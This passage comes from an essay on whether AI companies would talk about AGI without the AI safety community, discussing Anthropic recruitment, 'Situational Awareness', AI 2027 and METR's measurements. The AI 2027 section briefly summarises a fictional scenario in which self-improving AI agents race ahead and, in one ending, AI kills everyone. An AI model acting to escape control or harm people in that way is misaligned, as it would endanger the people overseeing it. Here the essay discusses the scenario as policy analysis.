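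The other participant replied that believing in AGI because it has become respectable is different from thinking independently about what comes next. Independent thinkers, this participant said, provide a "conceptual roadmap" and often follow it themselves. The participant claimed that most researchers, even at OpenAI and DeepMind, still didn't take superintelligence or self-improving AI seriously, and that people at Anthropic did, which helped the company catch up from far behind.

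It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's story the safety community explains, since Anthropic's founders had also built GPT-3 and knew more about scaling than almost anyone. But the community still supplies the company with staff. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, finds it very plausible that effective altruism will mainly end up as "a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic". He cites Habryka's claim that most of the movement's AI safety talent already works there, which he hasn't checked but thinks is not far off.

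The pipeline can also lead to companies that don't emphasise safety. In 2025 three people left Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and has close ties to the community, and started Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They had learned a lot about what AI could and couldn't do while measuring it at Epoch.

If the safety community disappeared, Anthropic could replace many of the recruits it draws from there, because it has plenty of money and a famous product. The new engineers might be equally good but care less about extinction. The company would still talk about AGI, but over time it might warn about it less.

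The supply of ideas is easier to test, because three influential pieces of work came from the community after ChatGPT had made AI famous.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's manifesto of June 2024, "Situational Awareness", is the best case for the reply. Aschenbrenner calculated that the effective computing power used to train leading models was growing roughly tenfold a year, because the computing power itself was growing about threefold and better methods were making each unit about three times as effective. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever secondary-school pupil. He expected the same trends to bring another jump of that size by 2027, which he thought could produce models able to do the work of AI researchers. Those models would then speed up further progress, and whichever country led would gain a decisive military advantage, so he concluded that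 the American government had to take charge.

Most of the ideas in Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" were already available. OpenAI and others had published scaling laws, Good had described the intelligence explosion, and Altman had reportedly been warning officials about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" since 2017. But Aschenbrenner combined these ideas into one readable argument for people in Washington, and five months later the congressional commission on China recommended an AGI project. Somebody else could have written something similar, since companies had good reason to want it, but a company's lobbyist would have been less credible than a 22-year-old who had just lost his job at OpenAI.

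A reader of the manifesto compared Aschenbrenner to a map seller. If his map shows a town that doesn't exist, buyers and sellers may all go there to trade and so create it. Similarly, a government that reads that its rival must be racing can start to race, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. Here advocacy had an effect beyond that of the companies' own talk of AGI. But the effect has been limited so far, since Congress never set up the project.

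### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. In the story, a fictional American company speeds up its research with AI agents, each generation helps build the next, and China steals one of the models. There are two endings, one in which the race continues and AI kills everyone, and another in which the company slows down in time.

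*AI 2027* treats AGI in 2027 as plausible but does not confidently predict it. The story was also meant to spread. Manuel, who shared it on a forum for effective altruists, called it the best-researched report of its kind he knew and urged people to send it to newcomers and sceptics.

In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether America might pause if AI got out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Karnofsky had feared that officials would react in roughly this way, by reading a warning about a race and thinking about how not to lose it. But Vance could have said the same about China without reading *AI 2027*, and the administration's Action Plan two months later did not discuss AGI.

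The effect of *AI 2027* on the companies is harder to see. Anthropic had given the White House its own date a month before *AI 2027* appeared, so it can't have taken the date from the published version. *AI 2027* had circulated in draft among people in the field, and some of its ideas may have spread that way. A researcher at OpenAI who had read the finished story thought its dates were too early. He expected several companies to release slightly better models steadily, rather than one company to leap ahead. People inside the companies evidently take the scenario seriously enough to argue with it, but they already had their own views.

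### METR's measurements

METR gives companies and their critics a way to measure AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The safety community values this measure highly. For example, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recommends an interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes, about "the most important graph in AI right now". The OpenAI researcher who doubted *AI 2027* also used METR's trend to explain what he expected instead.

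In the July 2026 exchange, the person who defended the community's continuing influence thought Barnes was underestimating how much METR speeds up AI. A chart with a steep, steady line is useful for raising money, and investors may trust it more because METR doesn't sell models. The chart may also show developers which abilities to work on next.

If METR closed, companies would still publish test results, since they compete on them, and customers would still notice that models could do longer jobs. But each company would choose tests it did well on, so investors and officials would find it harder to compare the results or tell how fast the field was moving. METR therefore probably makes the companies' claims more credible, and replacing it would take some time. But it also makes exaggerated claims easier to refute, so better measurement doesn't always help the AGI narrative.

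All three examples support part of the reply, because they show that the community still produces ideas that other people use. "Situational Awareness" also presented an idea to officials in a new form. But none of the three was necessary to make companies talk about AGI, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were all already doing so by June 2024.

### Whether, when and in which version

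Even without the safety community, AI companies would almost certainly be talking about AGI by now. Language models would have become profitable eventually, the idea of human-level machines was available from many sources, and a company with expensive computers to pay for has a strong reason to use that idea. This is the weakest of three things that "the companies would say this without the advocates" can mean, and the one with the strongest evidence.

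AI companies would probably have begun talking about AGI later. DeepMind was saying in 2010 that it wanted to build AGI, when LeCun did not yet have a lab at Facebook and Son was only making predictions. Without the safety community's conference and investors, the first well-known company to talk about AGI might have appeared in the mid-2010s, or in the early 2020s if the subject needed a successful language model to become respectable. Governments would then have had less warning and less time to start a race.

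Without the safety community, the biggest difference would have been in what companies say about AGI. Companies without roots in the community, such as Meta and Alibaba, promise personal assistants, better products and more cloud computing. Anthropic, which has those roots, also talks about misaligned models and the end of civilisation. It is unusually willing to give a date, too. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined Anthropic's official AGI forecast in 2025, it knew of no other AI company that had one. A government official who hears that AGI will arrive within two years and could kill everyone has more reason to act than one who hears that AI will make everybody more productive. So advocacy can add to the attention hazard by changing what companies say about AGI, even if they would have talked about it anyway.

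Some parts of this version no longer need much support from advocates. Altman and Meta's leaders now talk about superintelligence and self-improving AI to promote their plans, and competition with China is a useful argument for almost anyone seeking something from the US government. The fear of extinction depends more on advocates, because voicing it loses companies money and public goodwill. If advocates stopped today, company leaders who believe in the danger would probably keep mentioning it, but their successors might not. Governments would then still hear that AGI will be powerful, but even less about its danger.
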